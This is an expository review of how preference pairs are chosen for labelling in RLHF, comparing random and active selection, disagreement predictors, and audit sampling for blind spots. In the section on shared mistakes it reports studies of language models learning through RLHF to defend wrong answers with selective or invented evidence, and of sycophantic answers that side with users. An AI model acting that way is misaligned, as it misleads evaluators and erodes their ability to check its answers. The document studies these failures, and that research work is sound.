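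Random choice did better than selection in 17 of 27 comparisons on the main measure, the average win rate. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and each result is an average over three runs. With GPT-5 models as judges, random choice was ahead in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. On general instructions judged by the full GPT-5, the model trained on random pairs had a win rate of 54.7%, and the one trained on selected pairs had 49.0%, no improvement on the original model.

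Selection sometimes prevented a collapse, but the evidence that it stabilizes training is weak. When Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and didn't fall with selected ones. In one such collapse, the model gave empty replies to all 16 test prompts while its win rate rose above 70%. But results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 15.9 points) that a collapse in just one of three runs could explain the average. On general instructions, selection didn't prevent similar falls in Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, and with one judge Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and none with random ones.

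Each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took about 20 times as long with the selection rule (181 seconds) as without it (9 seconds). The extra time matters a good deal when an AI judge supplies labels for less than a cent each. If a person charged a dollar or more per label, three minutes of computing would probably add little to the total cost, and the rule's lower win rates would be the better reason to avoid it.

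The authors suggest that random pairs are already informative because the model being trained wrote the answers. The selection rule may also choose pairs that teach the model little, since the DPO loss is small when the judge confirms a preference the model already holds strongly.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in labels. Its algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF on 200,000. However, besides choosing which pairs to label, the algorithm updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and adds a small positive amount to every training signal. The comparison with ordinary RLHF changes all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much of the tenfold reduction came from choosing the pairs. The paper's forecast that one million labels could replace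 a billion extrapolates well beyond the experiment.

### The case for a clear winner

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend choosing pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. They had 30 language models answer each prompt and used an ensemble to estimate a score and an uncertainty for every answer. A selection rule then picked two of the answers, and an AI judge rated both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one.

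The two new rules are designed to pair a good answer with a bad one. DRTS draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB compares one answer's highest plausible score with another's lowest and picks the pair with the largest difference. Suppose answer A scores 2 ± 0.5, B scores 0 ± 0.2 and C scores 0.5 ± 1.5. The largest plausible gap is 2.5 − (−0.2) = 2.7 between A and B, and 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5 between A and C. DeltaUCB therefore chooses A and C, even though B has a lower estimated score than C. In this way it also explores answers whose scores are uncertain.

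The table shows how much the resulting data improved a chatbot trained with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, and a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2. Before training, the chatbot scored 0.506 and the reward model scored 0.290. The team treats differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| Rule | Pair it looks for | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
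| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two answers that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | A likely good answer and a likely bad one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer and a small model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For training the chatbot, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced more than twice the gain of random choice, while InfoMax and DTS did worse than random choice. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. More than half of DRTS's advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, but DRTS also did better on the other three benchmarks. Selection mattered less for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original full dataset.

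Melikidze and colleagues' explanation is that a large gap gives a less noisy signal. DTS often pairs two strong answers, so the label depends on a small difference between them. DPO then moves the model towards one and away from the other, even if both were good. Melikidze and colleagues' rules can also find much larger gaps than the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, because their answers come from 30 models of very different quality rather than from a single model. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree about selection.

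*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar recommendation, based on Anthropic's human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on all the pairs, ranked the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two answers, and kept those with the largest gaps. They trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a chatbot. GPT-4 compared the chatbot's answers with the ones people had preferred. With Llama-2-7B, keeping 60% of the pairs gave a win rate of 89.8%, compared with 80.1% for the full data and 80.5% for the best random subset. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 75.0%, 64.3% and 68.8%. The win rate fell again when they kept too few pairs, which they attribute to the remaining preferences being too simple.

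This method saves no labels, because it needs a reward model trained on every vote before it can discard any. Reward models trained on the filtered votes predicted human votes on test pairs no better than models trained on random subsets, though they were more confident. The improvement appears when GPT-4 judges the chatbots, so it isn't clear that people would have noticed it.

Their mathematical argument has a gap too. If a share p of people prefer A and the dataset records a single vote for A, the recorded loss differs from the average loss over everyone's votes by

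(1 − p) × (r_A − r_B).

Lin and colleagues treat the two factors separately and conclude that a high p means a small error. But in a reward model with correct scores, the factors change together. The error is 0 at a 50/50 split, rises to about 0.28 at 78/22 and falls to 0.15 at 95/5, so by this measure near-ties do almost no harm. A simpler argument supports the recommendation better: a single vote on a near-tie favours the less popular answer almost half the time.

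### What each kind of pair is good for

Both recommendations can be right because votes are used for different tasks. In a Bradley-Terry model, the information one vote gives about the size of the score gap is p(1 − p), which is also the vote's variance. For training a chatbot, the amount by which the chosen answer is better matters more. If a developer follows one vote instead of tossing a coin, the average improvement is (p − 0.5) times the gap.

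| People's votes | Score gap | Information about the gap | Average improvement from following one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 95/5 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 1.32 |

A vote on an evenly divided pair therefore helps most in locating the boundary between winning and losing answers, but it doesn't help improve a chatbot. The last column, though, applies only when the developer doesn't already know which answer is better, and with a 95/5 pair they often do.

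DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a version with 0.6 billion, and records the larger model's answer as preferred without asking anyone. It produced the best chatbot in the table, so a pair can evidently be excellent for training without needing a human label. However, it also produced by far the worst reward model and did poorly with two alternatives to DPO. Even so, a developer who wants clear winners for training should probably get most of them from an AI judge and keep human votes for pairs whose winner is uncertain.

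Clear differences also help when ranking models. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to find which of two models people prefer using as few judgments as possible. They prioritized the prompts on which the two models' answers differed most, measured from the probabilities each model gave to the words of its own answer. Up to ten people judged each comparison. The top fifth of prompts produced 54.6% fewer ties than a random fifth for two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and 22.4% fewer for two sizes of another model, Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, the same measure produced slightly more ties than random choice, while an alternative measure produced 9.9% fewer.

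Ties in this study include comparisons with almost equally split annotator votes, so the method tends to avoid disputed items as well as equally good answers. This is sensible for finding an overall winner quickly. With the selected prompts, the ranking after 20–30% of the judgments matched the ranking from all of them, while a random order could still give the wrong winner at 30%. But the final ratings of the two Dolly models were only 5.6 points apart, which implies that the better one wins 50.8% of comparisons, so getting their order right early is not much of an achievement. Boubdir and colleagues also warn that their method can under-represent prompts on which the models behave alike, so the early win rates shouldn't be used to estimate performance in ordinary use.

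### Pairs that more labels won't fix

A selection rule can keep choosing items from which the model learns nothing. The simplest case is an exact tie, where any rule that collects comparisons until one answer wins would never stop. Melo and colleagues mention another case, the noisy-TV problem, named after an agent that seeks novelty and gets stuck watching static. BAL-PM favours prompts unlike the ones it has already chosen. If nonsensical prompts are scattered widely through the language model's representation, BAL-PM will treat each one as new, and people will spend their time comparing answers to gibberish.

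Lin and colleagues report that when they kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead of the largest, the new reward models' accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. If these pairs were only near-ties, accuracy should have been about 50%. A possible explanation is that a reward model trained on all the votes ends up with a small gap wherever a vote contradicts the general pattern. The small-gap pairs would then include many such votes, and a model trained only on them would learn the reverse of the pattern. In a check on 512 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the recorded votes in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

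The experiment doesn't show whether these votes are mistakes or sincere minority opinions. Either way, a developer who sends people only the pairs with small margins risks building a training set with little usable signal. Mixing in random pairs would limit the damage. The developer could also set aside some of the selected pairs and track the reward model's loss on them. If the loss stays near 0.69 as labels on similar pairs accumulate, more such labels are unlikely to improve the model.

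### Who supplied the labels?

The main limitation of the two 2026 experiments on chatbot training is that no people labelled the selected pairs. Reward models and GPT-5 supplied the labels in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and a large language model supplied them in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The experiments test how efficiently a model learns from an AI judge, but they provide little evidence about human disagreement, because one verdict per pair can't show whether five people would have split 3/2.

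Human labels could change the results in either direction. People would probably contradict one another more on close pairs, which would strengthen the case for choosing pairs with clear winners. But annotators also disagree about length and format, so they might still disagree on a pair that an AI judge scores far apart.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared simulated and human labels on simulated control tasks such as robot movement, not on text. Their simulated annotator followed one fixed reward and gave the wrong answer 5–15% of the time. They trained reward models on 60 comparisons, chosen either at random or with the same formula as BALD, and tested five ways to estimate uncertainty. With simulated labels, the formula was significantly better than random choice for three of the five, but with labels from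 crowdworkers it didn't beat random choice for any.

The simulated annotator makes random errors around a single reward, as the reward models assume. Real annotators may have different priorities or change their minds, and a rule that relies on the model's uncertainty can then use up labels on differences the model can't represent. The study doesn't establish that this was the cause.

Even with simulated labels, selection helped most when the reward model was poor. Choosing comparisons raised an ordinary ensemble's average performance by 0.12 on the study's measure, but raised the performance of the team's new method by only 0.01, which wasn't statistically significant. The new method with random comparisons did about 0.04 better than the ensemble with chosen ones. A developer using an ordinary ensemble would therefore gain more from improving the reward model than from choosing the comparisons.

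| Study | Who supplied the labels | Who or what measured success | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | People | Human votes | 33% fewer labels on Reddit |
| Zhao and Jun | People, one vote per pair, plus a simulation | Human votes and reward models | More accurate predictions |
| Lin and colleagues | People, with a reward model as filter | GPT-4 | Higher win rates, no labels saved |
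| Boubdir and colleagues | People, up to ten per comparison | Human votes | Up to 54.6% fewer ties |
| Zhou and Biyik | A simulated annotator, then crowdworkers | How well the model predicts preferences | Gains for three of five methods, then none |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | AI judges and benchmarks | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Benchmarks | Large gains for clear winners |

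The first four studies in the table relied mainly on human labels, and their results are fairly favourable to selection. But all seven studies chose pairs by the model's uncertainty, the variety of the prompts or the predicted gap between the answers, rather than by how much people were likely to disagree. Baumler and colleagues' DAAL does use predicted human disagreement, and it needed far fewer judgments than random choice on their most disputed question. That question was about social media comments, though, where disagreement is much easier to predict than for pairs of chatbot answers.

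## What does aiming at predicted disagreement leave unseen?

A selection method that beats random choice on average can still have large gaps. If a developer sends people only the items they will probably disagree about, nobody checks the mistakes that nearly everyone makes or hears objections from groups outside the annotator pool. Weak predictors also miss most real disputes, and a developer who retrains a predictor only on the items it selected may never find out. Random choice has some of the same gaps, though, and it usually finds far fewer examples of a rare problem per label.

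### Mistakes that nearly everyone makes

The variance of a vote doesn't depend on which side has the majority, so it is 0.09 both when 90% of people judge an answer correctly and when 90% get it wrong. Suppose a false answer is persuasive enough to fool each annotator independently with probability 0.9. Five annotators will then approve it unanimously 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and a majority will approve it 99% of the time. A predictor trained on votes like these learns to predict little disagreement on such answers.

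Some questions mislead most people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried out 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, on 90 students. The share who answered correctly ranged from 19% on the hardest question to 88% on the easiest. Jones and colleagues wrote the questions to be difficult, so the results don't show how common misleading questions are in practice.

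In the main experiments, participants discussed some of the questions with an AI assistant and then answered again. Without feedback, an assistant that was consistently wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was consistently right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the rate fell to 21% for the wrong assistant and rose to 67% for the right one. People can learn whether to trust an assistant, but only if they find out whether its advice was right. Annotators who compare chatbot answers can't learn this if they are never told which answer was correct.

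Training on human approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of its answers they judged right rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chatbot preferences. The model's accuracy barely changed, but it had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

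These rates are well below 0.9. If every wrong answer had a 65% chance of fooling each evaluator, five evaluators would unanimously approve it only 12% of the time and split 88% of the time, so a good disagreement predictor could find many such answers. However, 65% is an average, and some answers probably fooled nearly everyone while others fooled few. The variance also falls slightly as the approval rate rises, from 0.24 at 41% to 0.23 at 65%. A developer who tracked only disagreement would see a small improvement while people approved far more wrong answers.

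Flattery can bias judgments in a similar way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants. In one, participants read about a conflict in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, and in the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives. Both times, they rated answers that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't. This suggests a bias that many people share, though a 9% gap between averages leaves room for plenty of disagreement and doesn't show that the error was unanimous. More votes from the same kind of people would measure the bias more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

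Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet people who discussed policies such as a four-day week with the more accurate version found it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy. The accuracy figures come from factual questions and the ratings from these policy discussions, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. People may simply have disliked how the model disagreed with them.

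People do notice flattery when it is obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the flattery became strong. Results on citations are also mixed. Users in *Search Arena* (2025) favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29). But voters on scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025) preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people penalise answers whose citations don't match the reference list. Shared mistakes seem to depend on the task and the judges, so using better-qualified annotators may avoid some of them, but collecting more votes from the original crowd probably won't.

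### Whether AI judges catch what people miss

AI judges can find some of the errors that people overlook. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summary sentences that people had marked as faithful to the source. All five AI judges flagged an unsupported claim in 13.9% of these sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A manual check of ten flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed four errors in the first and five in the second. About one in twenty of the sentences that people had passed therefore contained an error that all five judges flagged, though this estimate rests on a manual check of only 20 sentences. The typical error was one false detail in an otherwise accurate sentence.

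But AI models share mistakes too. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, when eight AI responses agreed on an answer, it was wrong 13.4–22.3% of the time on three standard benchmarks and 79.0% of the time on a much harder one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models both got a question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors were unrelated. A developer who looked for items on which AI models disagree would miss these errors, just as human votes don't reveal errors that people share.

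New evidence can sometimes expose a false consensus. *Unanimously Wrong* gave the models retrieved evidence against their unanimous answers, and they abandoned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate without giving them evidence changed none of 746 answers. Most of the wrong answers remained in both tests.

People and AI models also get many of the same items wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on 3,957 items with known answers, including questions about deception and unsafe actions by AI models. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. A router that always chose the right answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%. The committee and the model were both wrong on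 the remaining 22%, so sending those items to one rather than the other would not have helped. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that AI models find hard, so the share that both get wrong would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

Agreement within the committee was weak evidence that its answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.64 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Help from AI also made people's mistakes more like the model's. On items that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they could see three candidate answers written by Sonnet. The extra agreement between people and the model when people had help was partly agreement on the same mistakes.

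### People who were never asked

A predictor can't learn how people who never voted would disagree. In the hate-speech data that Baumler and colleagues used to test DAAL, 67.9% of annotators were cisgender, straight and white, but 0.4% of the comments targeted that group, so most annotators were judging attacks on other people. Baumler and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on such a pool could fail to flag content that harms a missing group, or could flag harmless speech by its members. In their experiments, DAAL could only use votes that had already been collected, so it couldn't add new annotators. Their Wikipedia data has no demographic information about the annotators, so it can't be used to check who is missing.

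A developer who looks only at overall disagreement can miss a small group's objection, even after recruiting a few members of each group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of annotators, and everyone in it finds a comment offensive while nobody else does. The variance of the labels is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than a fifth of its maximum. Five randomly chosen annotators will include nobody from the group 77% of the time. Even a perfect predictor of overall disagreement would rank this comment far below two answers that split people evenly over the use of bullet points.

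Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) address this in *When the Majority is Wrong* by predicting how the group a comment targets would rate it. One model predicts which groups the comment could harm. Another predicts how offensive each annotator would find it, using the text, the annotator's demographics and their answers to a short survey about online content. Together, the two models estimate the target group's ratings, which a developer can compare with the majority's. The developer can then send a comment to human reviewers when most people consider it harmless but the people it targets would probably object.

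The predictions are better than those of a model given no information about the annotators. The average error in the target group's mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points, or 22%, on a scale from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). But in a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right groups only 58% of the time, and at least some of them 81% of the time. The average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.69 points across all annotators but over 1.24 for transgender annotators, who are among the people whose views it is most important for such a system to predict accurately. Predictions were comparatively good for nonbinary and Native American annotators, so the problem isn't simply that small groups are hard to predict.

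These tests also cover only people who took part. The method can estimate the views of a group with a few members in the data, but nobody can check its estimates for a group with none. Fleisig and colleagues say that such modelling is no substitute for recruiting a representative pool, and suggest using it to find comments that need more judgments from a particular community. That seems the right use, because a wrong prediction then means collecting some extra labels instead of replacing the community's opinion without anyone noticing.

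### Disputes the predictor misses

Even when the right people are in the pool, today's predictors miss most disagreements. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 would divide people, and can send only 2,000 to annotators. The table shows how many divisive prompts the developer would find by sending the 2,000 highest-scoring ones, assuming the scores of divisive and other prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

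| Detector | AUROC | Divisive prompts found | Divisive prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Best detector on HelpSteer2 | 0.65 | about 940 | about 2,060 |
| A much better detector | 0.90 | about 1,670 | about 1,330 |
| A perfect detector | 1.00 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Zhang and colleagues measured the 0.65 figure on sharply divided pairs, so it may not apply exactly to a broader definition of "divisive". At 0.65, the detector finds 340 more divisive prompts than random choice. Even a perfect detector would miss 1,000 because of the limited budget. A bigger budget would find more, but to find 90% of the divisive prompts, the developer would have to send about 8,100 of the 10,000 to annotators, compared with 2,700 if the detector were perfect.

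The misses do the most damage if the developer assumes people agree on the unflagged prompts and lets an AI judge decide them all. About 2,060 of those 8,000 prompts, or 26%, are divisive, which is barely lower than the 30% in the whole collection.

A detector can also do worse than random choice on a particular kind of prompt. Suppose 300 of the divisive prompts concern a dispute that the detector doesn't recognise, such as one that is bitter in only one country, and it scores them like ordinary prompts. It flags about 15% of ordinary prompts, so it would find about 45 of the 300, while random choice would find 60. If it scored them as especially uncontroversial, it might find none.

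### Training on the items the predictor chose

These misses can become permanent if the developer keeps retraining the predictor on the items it selects. When the predictor overestimates disagreement on a topic, items on that topic go to annotators, who turn out to agree, and the next version of the predictor lowers its estimate. But when it underestimates disagreement, few items on that topic go to annotators, so the estimate may never change. If the developer tests the predictor only on the selected items, its accuracy may seem to improve even though the misses remain.

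In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) studied a related problem in the search for rare kinds of text. They wanted a classifier to find social media comments that attack religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training data. They started with 50 examples that all targeted Muslims, as a keyword search might produce, and 50 other comments. A selection method then chose 100 comments to label in each round.

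With uncertainty sampling, the final classifier found only 2% of the test comments that attacked other religious groups, fewer than with random choice. This is probably because the early classifier was confident these comments were harmless, so the method never selected them. With discriminative active learning, the final classifier found 55%. This method trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments that look least like those already labelled. It ignores the classifier's predictions, so it can select comments the classifier may be confidently wrong about. Its F1 score wasn't significantly different from the best method's, so overall scores alone wouldn't have shown a developer which kinds of hate speech a classifier was missing.

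The task was to find hate speech, not disagreement, and only 63 test comments attacked the omitted groups. With every method, more than four fifths of the comments the classifier flagged were false alarms. When Silcock and Löwe repeated the test on news articles, starting without any sports stories, almost every method still found sports stories. Feedback loops are therefore not certain, but they seem more likely when the target is hard to recognise. This is worrying for disputes over chatbot answers, which are very hard to predict.

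Baumler and colleagues train DAAL's entropy predictor once, on randomly chosen items, so its predictions can't narrow its own training data. This avoids part of the problem, but a developer whose prompts or annotators change over time would need to retrain the predictor on another random set.

### Disagreement that aggregation removes

Some disagreement disappears before a predictor can learn from it, because a developer keeps only the majority's choice or someone edits the votes, as in the RLTHF experiments. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that developers get high agreement scores by removing dissenting annotators or labels, then mistake the resulting consensus for quality.

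*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers some evidence against the defence of this practice, which is that many dissenting votes are mistakes. The evidence comes from posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive, and highlighted the words that justified their label. Pairs who chose different labels highlighted largely the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. This suggests that people noticed the same things but differed on what counts as hateful. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because an inattentive annotator might also highlight an obvious slur. On these disputed posts, the predictions of three trained models matched the majority label about 70% of the time.

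Aggregation can remove majority views as well. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to prompts about local issues. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three answers and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. On those prompts, a rule that keeps only the most popular answer would discard at least one other answer that most of the participants accepted.

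One of their examples asks when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on which event the person has in mind. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against obligations at work. The single-winner rule would drop this second answer.

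The 79% is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. Tolerant participants could therefore have produced the result even if the answers didn't appeal to different cultural perspectives. On 41% of prompts, the most popular answers were tied, so the choice of winner was arbitrary. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had merits, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

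Preference pairs hide the same information. If all five raters accept both answers but slightly prefer the first, the vote is 5/0, and training lowers the second answer's score as if it were bad. If the raters accept both answers but disagree about which is better, the vote splits, and a developer who aims at disagreement buys more judgments on a pair that nobody objects to. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable would distinguish both cases from a serious dispute.

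A chatbot usually has to give one answer, so dropping a second acceptable one does little harm on any single prompt. But the harm adds up if answers from the same perspective lose every time. Once people have voted, keeping their individual votes costs almost nothing and lets a developer check for that pattern later. A developer who kept only the winners would have to pay for the votes again to check.

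### What random choice misses

Choosing items at random would not fix most of these problems. Annotators would see some persuasive wrong answers but would still approve them. Random choice also can't include people outside the pool or restore deleted votes. It does help with weak predictors and feedback loops, because a model's misjudgment can't make any kind of item less likely to reach a person.

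That advantage is small when a problem is very rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a system to detect harmful content. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, a developer who labelled 2,000 random prompts would have a 45% chance of finding no self-harm and a 71% chance of finding no hateful threats.

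OpenAI combined random choice with two kinds of selection, picking prompts that the current model scored as likely to be harmful and prompts it was least sure about. About 40% of the selected samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For the same number of labels, selection found 10 to 22 times as many examples in each category. Aiming at predicted disagreement is unlikely to help nearly as much, because disagreement detectors are much weaker and disputes are far more common than threats. In the example with 10,000 prompts, it found about 1.6 times as many divisive prompts as random choice.

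OpenAI's method also depended on knowing what to look for. Markov and colleagues wrote definitions of each category and used a language model to write examples where they lacked real ones. A model trained this way can find more of the harms that somebody has already described. There is little reason to expect it to select a harm that nobody has thought of, and it may give such content a confident low score. Random sampling would find that content only as often as it occurs, which is about once in every 6,000 labels for a harm as rare as hateful threats.

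## How can the blind spots be measured and reduced?

A developer can find out how much a disagreement predictor misses by having people review a random sample of the prompts it didn't flag. This takes a few hundred reviews and works even if the predictor is poor. But it only catches problems that the reviewers recognise. Mistakes that everyone shares and objections from people outside the reviewer pool need other remedies, and most of those cost more.

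### Checking what nobody flagged

An audit sample is a random set of items that people review regardless of the predictor's output. Suppose a predictor flags 2,000 of 10,000 prompts. The developer randomly picks 800 flagged prompts and 200 unflagged ones, and reviewers look for problems in the model's answers.

| Group | Prompts | Reviewed | Problems found | Rate | Estimated problems in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
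| Flagged | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 20% | 400 |
| Not flagged | 8,000 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 240 |

The reviewers found problems in 166 of 1,000 answers, but 16.6% is far too high an estimate for the whole collection, because four fifths of the reviews went to the flagged fifth of prompts, where problems are most common. The rate was 20% among flagged prompts and 3% among the rest. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 3% = 6.4%, or 640 problems. More than a third of them are among the unflagged prompts, despite the lower rate there.

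The estimate of 240 is rough because it is based on six problems. The 95% interval for the 3% runs from about 1% to 6%, so the number of hidden problems could be from about 90 to 510. If the 400 is about right, the flags catch between 44% and 82% of all problems, a share known as recall. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses simulations to show that a platform can estimate its recall efficiently by sorting content with a classifier and sampling from each group.

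A wide interval is still much better than none. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that the labels alone put no limits on the rate among unreviewed items. If reviewers had checked all 2,000 flagged prompts and nothing else, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%.

The 800/200 split is good for finding problems but poor for estimating the overall rate. It finds 166 problems, while 1,000 prompts drawn at random would find about 64. But its estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with about three quarters of a point for the random draw. The square-root rule would put roughly 370 reviews on flagged prompts and 630 on the rest, which reduces the error to about two thirds of a point and still finds about 93 problems. That seems a better compromise for a developer who doesn't yet know how much the predictor misses.

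An audit that finds no problems may have missed rare ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no problems in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication. After 300 random prompts without a problem, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 80 problems among the 8,000 unflagged prompts. Ruling out the 0.017% rate that OpenAI found for hateful threats would take about 17,600 prompts without a problem.

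### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

There is another way to reach the 6.4%. Each flagged prompt had an 800/2,000 = 0.4 chance of review, and each unflagged one had a 200/8,000 = 0.025 chance. Dividing 1 by these chances means counting each problem 2.5 times in the flagged group and 40 times in the unflagged group, and 160 × 2.5 + 6 × 40 = 640. This is inverse-probability weighting, and it also works when every item has a different chance:

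estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i.

The sum runs over the reviewed items. Here y_i is 1 if item i has a problem and 0 if not, and π_i is the item's chance of selection. An item with a problem adds 1/π_i with probability π_i and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even if the predictor set the chances badly.

Weighting each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, because they never appear in a sample. Giving those items a tiny chance avoids the bias but makes the estimate noisy. If a problem had a 1 in 1,000 chance of review, nearly every sample would miss it, and the rare sample that included it would count it as 1,000 problems.

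*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, which keeps every chance above zero. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

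They also simulated what happens when the risk score gets worse. Making it much worse widened the interval by 63% but shifted the estimate by less than 0.3% of its value. Relying too heavily on the score did more harm. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with tiny chances of selection then dominated the estimate.

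Weights can't reliably correct for gaps that nobody planned. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) gives the example of a platform that reviews the highest-scoring videos first to remove bad ones quickly, which leaves mostly low-scoring videos unreviewed. Grouping videos by score and weighting the groups can correct for this only if the unreviewed videos in each group are no better or worse than the reviewed ones.

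### Letting predictions choose the labels

If a model can predict which items have problems, the developer can use its predictions in the estimate as well as in the selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from the model's prediction f_i for every item and use the human labels only to correct it:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ [ f_i + (y_i − f_i) × ξ_i / π_i ],

where ξ_i is 1 if people labelled item i and 0 if they didn't. Suppose a model gives every flagged prompt a 15% chance of a problem and every unflagged prompt a 2% chance. It then expects 300 + 160 = 460 problems. In the audit sample, reviewers find 160 problems where the model expected 120, and six where it expected four. The corrections are 40 × 2.5 = 100 and 2 × 40 = 80, which brings the total back to 640. The predictions haven't made this estimate any more precise, because they are the same for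 every prompt in a group. A model that could tell the prompts within a group apart would leave smaller errors to correct, and the interval would be narrower.

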